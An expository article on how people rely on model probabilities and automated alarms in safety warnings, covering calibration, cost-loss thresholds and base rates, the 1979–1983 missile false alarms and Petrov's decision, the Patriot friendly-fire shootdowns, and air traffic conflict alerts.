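# Human-AI decision support in safety warnings: trust, calibration and overreliance on model probabilities

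## From a probability to a warning: the basic ideas

A safety warning is a message that prompts people to protect themselves before a danger reaches them. In most fields a person still decides whether to send one, such as a forecaster for a storm, a doctor for an infection, or a military officer for a missile. Increasingly, that person sees a computer model's output, either a probability or a plain alarm, an arrangement researchers call human-AI decision support. How well it works depends on the quality of the model and on how much the person relies on it, which can be too much or too little.

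A forecaster sees a thunderstorm on her radar, and a model puts the chance of a tornado at 20%. She has only a few minutes to issue a warning that would give people time to shelter. If the model's figure is accurate, four in five such warnings will be false alarms. Whether she should still warn has a fairly definite answer once she knows what the 20% means, what the downsides of a warning are and what she can add from her own evidence.

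### What a 20% forecast claims

A probability is meaningful only when its event, place and period are specified. Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, trained models to forecast severe weather two to six hours ahead. Their percentages give the chance of large hail, damaging wind or a tornado within 36 km of a point during those hours. A forecaster who took such a figure for the chance of a tornado in one town would be badly wrong. They used the wide radius because the models showed little or no skill at 9 or 18 km.

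Once the event is clear, the test of the number is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Of all the storms to which the model gives 20%, about 20% should produce a tornado. A single storm cannot settle the matter either way, so the test takes a long record. Suppose a model has made 1,000 forecasts and has only ever used three values:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that followed | Observed frequency |
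|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600 | 48 | 8% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 42 | 42% |

The 20% forecasts are well calibrated, the 3% forecasts are much too low and the 50% forecasts are somewhat too high. Meteorologists plot this kind of table as a reliability diagram, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Where points lie above the diagonal, the stated probabilities are too low, and where they lie below it, the probabilities are too high. The model in *Improving Medium Range Severe Weather Prediction through Transformer Post-processing* (2025) forecasts severe weather three to six days ahead, and its higher probabilities tend to be too low.

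Discrimination is separate from calibration. It is how well a forecast distinguishes events from non-events, whatever probabilities it gives them. The imaginary model discriminates tolerably well, since events grew more frequent with each step up in probability. If its three values were 1%, 2% and 3% instead, it would discriminate equally well but be very poorly calibrated. Conversely, events followed 150 of the 1,000 forecasts, a base rate of 15%, so a model that always gave 15% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the dangerous storms.

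Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to fix. Flora and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the output of all their models, which adjusts the probabilities to fit the observed frequencies without reversing their order. The models still differed afterwards. One, an image-processing neural network, gave probabilities up to 100%, but those between 30% and 80% were too high. Another, which adds up the output of many small decision trees, had the best calibration but never went above 60%. How much this matters depends on the probability at which a user acts. The models performed about equally well at thresholds of 20–25%, but the tree-based model would never have reached a threshold of 70%.

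### The warning threshold

Where, then, should the forecaster act? Suppose a warning costs C whether or not a tornado comes, counting the interrupted work and some wear on the public's patience. Suppose also that a tornado without a warning causes a loss L that the warning would have avoided. (Losses that no warning can prevent, such as flattened houses, occur either way and drop out.) If the probability of a tornado is p, a warning costs C for certain and silence costs p × L on average. Warning is the cheaper course when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

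p > C/L.

This is the cost-loss model, and C/L is the warning threshold. With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. If the probability of a tornado is 20%, the average loss without a warning is 4, while the cost of warning is 1. The forecaster should therefore warn, even though there will probably be no tornado.

The threshold for a warning depends on how bad each kind of error is, so it need not be 50%. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets it at the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. This equals C/L, because a missed tornado costs L and a warned one costs C, so the miss adds L − C. In the example, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), again 5%. In the paper's flood-warning illustration, a yellow warning goes out at 50%, which implies that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. An orange warning, for higher water, goes out at 25%, which implies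 that a miss is three times as bad. A forecasting model cannot supply these ratios, because they are judgements about lives, money and patience. Two competent forecasters who agree on the 20% probability may still disagree about them.

The rule also depends on calibration. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that acting at C/L is optimal when the forecast is perfectly calibrated. For its own icing forecasts, the study tried a range of thresholds at each cost-loss ratio, rather than adopting C/L as the operating threshold, and recorded the greatest value that any of them achieved. This measures a forecast's potential value but gives little indication of what a road manager would gain from a threshold fixed in advance.

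The first row of the table shows how miscalibration can affect a warning. The model's probability is 3%, the true figure is 8%, and the warning threshold is 5%. A forecaster who trusts the model therefore issues no warning in any of the 600 cases. Forty-eight events follow, at a loss of 960, where 600 warnings would have cost 600. The error in the last row is larger in percentage points, 50% for a true 42%, but it does no harm because both figures call for a warning. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states the general point that a wrong probability adds cost only where the right one would have led to a different action. The paper uses the same cost-loss rule to decide when a person should review a possibly faulty answer. A model can therefore look good on average and still fail near the threshold a service uses to make its decisions. The forecaster cannot see this from the screen,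 and experimenters have tested what people do when an AI's stated confidence is wrong.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Many systems give no probability, only an alarm. Imagine one that watches 10,000 storms, of which 1% produce a tornado. It detects 80% of the tornadoes and sounds falsely for 5% of the harmless storms. Those are decent figures. Of the 100 tornadic storms it flags 80, and of the 9,900 harmless ones it flags 495, so it raises 575 alarms in all. The chance that any one of them is real is

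80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event follows, is therefore 86%, although the false positive rate, the share of harmless storms that trigger a warning, is only 5%. Harmless storms are so numerous that even this small fraction of them produces far more warnings than the real events do. If 10% of the storms produced tornadoes, 64% of the system's warnings would be correct with the same error rates.

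Under the cost-loss rule, alarms with an 86% false alarm ratio can still be worth heeding, because the 14% chance that an alarm is correct is well above the 5% threshold. Heeding all 575 alarms costs 575, while ignoring them costs 80 × 20 = 1,600. But people may stop heeding them. In their 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of what they called disuse, the neglect of automation. They put part of the blame on designers who overlook the base rate when they trade false alarms against misses. In the cost-loss model, a warning that nobody acts on avoids no loss, so L shrinks and the threshold rises.

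People can also believe an alarm too readily. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), argue that overreliance is often a form of base-rate neglect. For example, a user hears that the system detects 80% of events and assumes that an alarm has an 80% chance of being real. They propose this mechanism and present a prototype interface, but report no experiment of their own. Their explanation also fits alarms better than probabilities. A calibrated 14% chance of a tornado already accounts for how rare tornadoes are, so a forecaster who lowers it for that reason counts the rarity twice.

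### Adding one's own evidence

The forecaster usually has evidence of her own. Suppose a trained spotter phones in a rotating cloud base. The model has no access to spotters' calls, and such a report is three times as likely when a tornado is coming as when it isn't. The forecaster can combine the report with the model's probability using Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds, the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event. A model probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

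The multiplication is valid only if the spotter's report is independent of the model's inputs, both among storms with tornadoes and among storms without. If the evidence is instead a patch of rotation in radar data that the model has already used, the probability stays at 20%, and raising it to 43% counts the same evidence twice. When the forecaster's evidence partly overlaps with the model's, the right multiplier is somewhere between 1 and 3.

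Double counting can also prevent a warning. Suppose the model gives 12% for a storm whose rotation looks weak, and the forecaster lowers that by a factor of three because of the weak rotation, which the model's figure already reflects. Her estimate falls to about 4%, below the threshold, so she doesn't issue a warning.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The study scored the readings against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI alone did better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal reader who combined the AI's evidence with the human's would have done better still, scoring 0.88 against the AI's 0.85 on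 a standard measure of discrimination that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

On average, the radiologists' accuracy did not improve, even though they moved their stated probabilities about 18% of the way towards the AI's. Their readings improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, but got worse when its probability was intermediate. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

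To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which the logarithm of the final odds is a weighted sum of two terms, one for the AI's evidence and one for the radiologist's own. For a perfect Bayesian, both weights are 1, and the AI's term counts only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its evidence as independent of theirs although both came largely from the same image. Underweighting alone still moves a radiologist in the right direction, though not far enough, so the AI can help but never hurt, but ignoring the overlap can leave a radiologist worse off than with no AI at all. The experiment used old cases and, because most chest diseases have no definitive test, a standard based on expert opinion. Its results held under several other ways of constructing that standard.

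Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when AI assistance should make a person's decisions worse. In their model, the benefit of an AI is the new information it brings minus a penalty for misusing that information, and both depend on the share of the AI's information that the human already has. With little overlap, even a person who ignores the overlap gains from the AI. With a middling amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When the overlap is large, it is always better for either the human or the machine to decide alone. A better AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap if it draws on the same sources as before. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that when human and machine are equally well informed, each side's evidence should get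 a weight of 1/(1 + λ), where λ runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. At complete overlap each counts for half, but a person who neglects the overlap gives the AI the same weight at every level of λ. These theorems describe idealised people, but in practice they show that a forecaster needs to be told which data the model has already used.

An alarm with no probability attached makes the calculation harder, because the user has to guess how strong the evidence is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 US residents judged from photographs how likely a person was to be over 21, saw an AI recommendation with no probability, and could then revise their estimates. Bayes' rule predicts large changes in the middle of the scale and small ones near certainty: evidence that multiplies the odds by 3 raises a belief of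 50% to 75%, but one of 5% only to about 14%. Across 60,252 judgements, participants did nearly the reverse. They changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted something they were almost sure of, and hardly at all when it confirmed what they leaned towards. Telling some of them how accurate the AI was did not remove the pattern. Guessing ages for a small bonus is very different from responding to safety warnings, but the result suggests that an unexplained alarm may have the most influence on people who were nearly certain that nothing was wrong.

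### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Reliance means letting the machine's output, including the absence of a warning, determine what one does. It becomes overreliance when the machine is wrong and one's own information, or a reasonable check, would have shown the error. Underreliance means rejecting or neglecting output that would have led to a better decision. Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is the better guide, and not otherwise.

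Whether a forecaster has overrelied on a model depends largely on whether she skipped a reasonable check. If she warns at 20% and no tornado forms, she may still have made a sensible decision. But if a call to a spotter would have shown that the apparent rotation was radar interference from a wind farm, and she had time to call but didn't, that would be overreliance.

Overreliance often arises from automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. According to Mikhaylova and colleagues, Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers coined the term when they studied accidents in which pilots had relied too heavily on flight management systems. Agarwal and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean giving the machine's evidence more weight than one's own. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong alarm or recommendation, and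 errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the machine did not flag it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe an error of omission on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Omissions are the more insidious error because the system is usually right to stay quiet. The imaginary alarm system gave no alarm for 9,425 storms, and only 20 of them produced a tornado, about one in 470. Its users learn that checking storms without an alarm is nearly always wasted effort. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports an experiment that tested whether an automated aid causes omissions or people would have missed the same events anyway. Participants did the same tasks with the same events, some with the aid and some without, and the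 aid did cause the omissions. It also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail. Removing it would lose that benefit, so designers have looked for remedies that keep the aid and change how people use it.

### Trust and reliance

Too much trust in machines is at most part of the explanation. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that the machine will help one reach one's goals when things are uncertain, and write that it "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". An operator may trust an aid but be too busy to switch it on, or distrust it but follow it because the workload leaves no alternative. Parasuraman and Riley had also listed trust as only one influence on the use of automation, alongside workload and risk, and had found that individuals differed so much that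 use was difficult to predict.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so their answers accounted statistically for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Participants who trusted the AI less were more likely to look at the underlying evidence; one said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust that leads people to check the evidence is useful in a warning service.

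Trust also does not settle at the right level by itself. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed each of 418 members of the British public 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, some of them wrong. Participants' trust did not move steadily closer to the AI's actual performance over the 15 cases. They also struggled to distinguish the questions about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so such questionnaires may not measure these separately. However, participants saw only 15 cases and had no outcomes to learn from, whereas a forecaster can see the next morning what happened.

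Measuring reliance directly is better, but researchers disagree on how to score it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing scoring schemes. Suppose a person judges a case wrongly, then sees the same wrong answer recommended and keeps it. Under the oldest scheme, this counts as overreliance because the final answer matches bad advice. A scheme introduced in 2023 excludes the case because the person changed nothing and would have been wrong without the advice. Under the third, which tracks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed, it counts as "detrimental reliance". The same behaviour can therefore raise the overreliance rate in one paper but not in another. The newer schemes also require a record of what the person thought before seeing the machine's output. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected one,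 but nearly all of them tested lay people rather than professionals.

All three schemes assume that advice is either right or wrong, but a probability of 20% is neither. It is fairer to judge a warning by whether the forecaster acted well given the probability, her own evidence and the costs. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the broader objection that matching trust to a machine's merits makes sense only where the options, outcomes and goals are settled beforehand. Their example is a hiker who takes the path that an AI correctly identifies as shorter, finds no shelter on it when a storm breaks, and is hurt. Warnings come closer to meeting this condition than most decisions do, because the event is defined and the choice is whether to warn, but the goals are less settled. A forecaster who has to answer for a missed tornado and a shopkeeper who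 closes for every false alarm will put different values on C and L, so the model's 20% may justify a warning under the forecaster's values but not under the shopkeeper's.

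## Missile warning: false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. The officers who judge these warnings have minutes to decide. The base rate of real attacks is close to zero, but an error in either direction could kill millions of people.

In 1979 and 1980 four American command posts shared the work of missile warning. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado gathered data from all the warning satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command centres. The satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and the radars track the missile itself, so a real attack should appear on both. The satellites, and a radar that watched for missiles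 from submarines, also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers at SAC and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's conclusions with much of the evidence behind them.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), states that warning officers held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to assess readings that might have meant a threat to North America. They moved to the next level, a threat assessment conference, four times, because of a rocket body falling out of orbit, a test scenario, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. They never convened the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

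The warning triggered by the rocket body included a confidence rating. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski from his military assistant, reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile. The missile was predicted to land 150 nautical miles off the coast of Oregon. The rating presumably measured how well the object's path matched a missile's, and did not account for how unlikely it was that anyone would start a nuclear war with a single missile aimed at the sea.

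### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack got into NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected no missiles or launches.

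Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged the threat to be spurious in under six minutes. According to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, however, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown also wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was defending his own department's system to the president.

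The defensive reaction is clearer. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. It also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, in which Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. Its date is uncertain, since the Archive's history places the call in November 1979 and Kimball places it in June 1980.

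Nobody ever established how the test data reached the live screens. After four months of testing, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. In response, NORAD moved testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

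### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

The next false warnings came from messages that NORAD continuously sent to the other posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 28 May 1980 a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos, and SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to raise an alert. Longer episodes followed in June. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no missiles, so its staff could not see what they were sending out.

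*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) pieces together the timeline for 3 June from several official accounts, which do not fully agree:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
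| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the conference to a threat assessment |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

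At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already hit the United States, and the officers reading it could tell for themselves that this was false.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every post had recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The lack of sensor detections was the strongest reason. NORAD's figures were supposed to summarise the sensor data, so without any detections behind them they were evidence only of a fault. The sensors were also easy to check. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, and that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

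SAC started its bombers' engines because its duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of attack, whatever the other evidence. The cost-loss rule partly justifies this instruction. Starting engines uses some fuel and disrupts sleep, while bombers caught on the ground would be lost, so even a very small chance of attack could justify the alert. A nuclear counterstrike on a false alarm would be catastrophic and irreversible, so it requires near certainty. The same warning screen can therefore justify starting engines while falling far short of justifying a counterstrike. Hart and Goldwater called SAC's move prudent and denied that the country had been close to nuclear war.

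An alert may do more harm than wasting fuel and sleep, however, because the other side can see it. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive's history, reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own and set off a chain reaction, and a defense official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good. The history also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the same false alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led more nervous officers to launch the bombers.

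SAC's second alert is harder to defend. To find the fault, NORAD put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June, and on 6 June the false missiles returned. By then the officers knew that the display could show missiles that did not exist, so 2,000 missiles on the screen were much weaker evidence of an attack than they had been three days before. SAC nevertheless sent its crews to their aircraft again. About a minute and a half later NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false missiles had appeared.

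The Pentagon's decision to convene a higher-level conference at 02:49 on 3 June is also puzzling, since NORAD had called the information false nine minutes earlier. Hart and Goldwater explain it as a way to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this explanation far too generous and suggests that the officers were probably just following their checklists, which didn't cover what to do when they distrusted the machine. The conference caused the Pacific Command's aircraft to take off. The officers had judged the evidence correctly, but their procedures still moved them towards a higher alert.

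Several repairs made the check against the sensors more reliable. SAC's duty officer now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's figures under most conditions before alerting the bombers. NORAD added a screen showing what it sent to the other posts, and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack. Brown also told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one.

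### September 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. The Soviet Union had recently added satellites to its warning system, hoping to extend its notice of an attack from about 15 minutes to about 30. One of them had reported a missile launch from Montana, and four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the launches were real. The system graded the alert's reliability as "highest", he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), but he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

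Sunlight probably caused the 1983 false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the missile field and the sun were in line at the time, so high clouds over Montana could have reflected sunlight that looked like rocket exhaust. The designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out such background light, but near the equinox it had the opposite effect.

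Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the warning. The best known is that nobody starts a war with five missiles. His briefings had always described an American attack as massive. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he was also deputy head of the department responsible for the warning system's algorithms, spent most of his time refining its software, and knew that the system had gone into service before it was ready.

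A calculation with invented figures shows why the argument is strong. Suppose that in that tense autumn the chance of an American attack on any one night was 1 in 10,000, that the new and unfinished system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, and that a real attack would certainly trigger it. After an alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Now suppose that only one real attack in 50 would begin with as few as five missiles, whereas half of all false alarms would show so few. That divides the odds by 25, and the probability falls to about 0.4%. The system would have had to be far more reliable, or a five-missile attack far more plausible, for war to be the more likely explanation.

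The additional launches and the top reliability grade should have changed this very little. All five detections came from one satellite seeing clouds lit by the same sun, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that an alert strong enough to pass them all made him suspicious. His suspicion was reasonable if the checks all used the same signal, because a bright enough reflection could then pass every one.

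Petrov also said that radar operators had seen no missiles. If these were the ground radars, as Russia Matters reports, this was much weaker evidence of a false alarm than the lack of detections by American sensors in 1980. The ground radars could detect a missile only after it had risen above the horizon, roughly 15 minutes into its flight, and Petrov decided in under five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The radars would have shown nothing by then even if an attack had begun.

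Nearly everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave long after the event. His commander, General Yuri Votintsev, made the incident public in the early 1990s, and analysis of the satellite's position supports the technical part of the story, but neither can confirm what Petrov was thinking. He told one reporter of "a funny feeling in my gut", and he may have thought of the tidier arguments, or given them more weight, only afterwards. In 2013 he put the odds at 50–50 and said he had never been sure. An officer who believed that would normally report the alarm along with his doubts, because a 50% chance of attack is ample reason to prepare. But Petrov also told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him had he reported an attack. He seems to have treated his report as if it would settle whether to retaliate, and a 50% chance of attack is far too low to justify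 retaliation.

Petrov was probably not the last barrier to a nuclear war. The alert went to the General Staff automatically, and people well above him would have had to decide on any response. Soviet planning also relied on striking back after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, not on a warning alone. Still, he correctly judged the alarm to be false under great pressure, and he thought his colleagues, who had all trained as professional soldiers, would have reported it as real.

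### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, performs a similar task at much shorter range. Its computers use radar data to identify each object, including a missile's type, and to predict where the missile will land. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the result as an icon on a screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded signal that friendly ones should answer.

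During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that another battery mistakenly tracked a third friendly fighter, whose pilot bombed the battery's radar. Patriot also appears to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is consistent with two out of eleven.

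That error rate is unacceptable for a weapon, as the Army said. But Patriot still correctly identified roughly four in five of the targets it engaged, while the nuclear warning systems had never correctly warned of an attack. A Patriot officer therefore had much better grounds for believing the screen than Petrov did, which made the errors harder to catch. A Patriot battery also could not undo a hit on an aircraft, whereas SAC could shut its engines down again after a false alarm.

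The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that crews should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported from the published summary. The systems for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, and Patriot could not combine its radar data with data from other battlefield sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the board, which was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed it.

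Giving Patriot crews a larger role would not have been enough unless they also had information on which to base a different decision. In 1980 the duty officers could compare the computer's output with the sensor readings. A Patriot officer who doubted an icon had an unreliable identification signal and no combined picture from other radars. Training had also weakened officers' own judgement. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking everything else in the air had weakened. Crews trained this way would tend to expect a missile, although friendly aircraft were also in the sky.

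### What a human in the loop can do

The cases of Petrov and the 1980 duty officers, often cited as proof that a human in the loop prevents disaster, show that people can catch a machine's error. They are weak evidence of how well people judge alarms in general, because none of the nuclear alarms was real. An officer who dismissed every alarm unread would have had a perfect record. Testing whether officers can tell real attacks from false alarms would also require real nuclear missile attacks, and there have been none. Hart and Goldwater saw this problem and asked whether controllers who were so good at recognising false data could have handled a real attack that began with false data.

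Publicity also biases the sample toward successful overrides. An officer who rejects a correct alarm about something less than nuclear war seldom becomes known outside the service. The Patriot batteries had human operators and still shot down two friendly aircraft. There are too few incidents to estimate how often human review helps, but they suggest that it depends on whether the person has separate evidence, knows how to read it and may act on it. The duty officers of 1980 had separate evidence and knew how to read it, but their instructions limited how they could act on it.

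The June 1980 false alarms bear on proposals to use AI in nuclear warning. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that AI "should not be in the loop" or make decisions about using nuclear weapons. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* quotes him but argues that this settles less than it appears to, because the people who decide already depend on computer-processed information. In 1980 officers gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though their own sensors contradicted it. If the screen had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment of the situation, calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the AI reached that assessment either.

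The difficulty would grow if the AI had already combined the satellite and radar data, because an officer who then checked the radar might count the same evidence twice. The raw readings would still expose a fault like the one in 1980, when the summary showed missiles that no sensor had detected. But officers could catch such a fault only if the readings stayed on the screen and the officers kept practising how to read them, which the Patriot crews had largely stopped doing for aircraft.

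## Air traffic and cockpit alerts: alarms that state how likely they are

Air traffic controllers work with alarms every day. Some of these alarms are true, unlike the nuclear alarms, so researchers can compare how controllers respond to true and false ones. Psychologists have also run experiments on what people do when an alarm is often wrong, and on whether it helps if the alarm shows how likely the danger is.

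### How a conflict alert works

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow, which controllers call a loss of separation. A loss of separation breaches a safety margin, but the aircraft usually do not come close to colliding.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the steps that the alert systems share. Designers choose a separation limit and a look-ahead time. The computer projects each aircraft's path as far as the look-ahead time and calculates how far apart the aircraft will be at each point. The alert goes off if any of those distances is at or below the limit.

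Suppose the limit is 5 nautical miles, and two aircraft at the same height are approaching head-on at a combined 15 nautical miles a minute. With a look-ahead time of two minutes, the alert goes off when they are 35 miles apart. With one minute, it goes off at 20 miles. The look-ahead time cannot be very short, because the controller has to notice the alert, decide what to do and radio the pilot, who then has to turn the aircraft. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, puts the minimum for all this at 20 seconds.

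A long look-ahead time causes more false alerts, however, because the computer has no information about what the aircraft will do next. One of the two may be due to turn away in 12 seconds, but the computer projects it straight ahead and issues an alert anyway. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review of alarm research for the FAA, reports that the earlier of two kinds of conflict alert in the US system predicts a loss of separation within 120–180 seconds, which is long enough for either aircraft to change course.

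Designers could also cut false alerts by requiring stronger evidence of a conflict. They keep the alert threshold low because a missed conflict could kill everyone on two aircraft, while a needless turn wastes a little time and fuel. Giving the system better information avoids this trade-off. Engineers have built a prototype that uses the altitudes controllers have assigned to aircraft, and 8% of its separation alerts were false, compared with 85% for the existing system near airports.

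Allendoerfer and colleagues examined radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts from 5 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. Controllers did not respond to 62% of en route alerts and 44% of terminal alerts. None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. In 67% of the cases where controllers did act, they acted before the alert.

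The researchers estimated that 81–87% of the alerts were nuisances, which gave the controller no useful information. A nuisance alert can still be correct, for example if it goes off while the controller is already giving the instruction that will keep the two aircraft apart. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. The detector has worked correctly, but the household thinks of it as a false alarm.

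Most of the ignored alerts therefore probably needed no response. But the FAA commissioned the study because of a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly answered an alert. US accident investigators had reached similar conclusions in 11 investigations since 2002. Failures this rare would probably not appear in a sample of 607 alerts, so the good outcomes in the sample do not rule them out.

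### The cry-wolf effect

Each nuisance alert makes the controller stop, look and then return to the interrupted task. After many false alarms, people may respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. They may also silence the alarm. At one American facility, someone muted the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Ruskin and colleagues report that on the oil rig *Deepwater Horizon*, a gas alarm had been disabled for a year before the disaster so that false alarms would not wake the crew.

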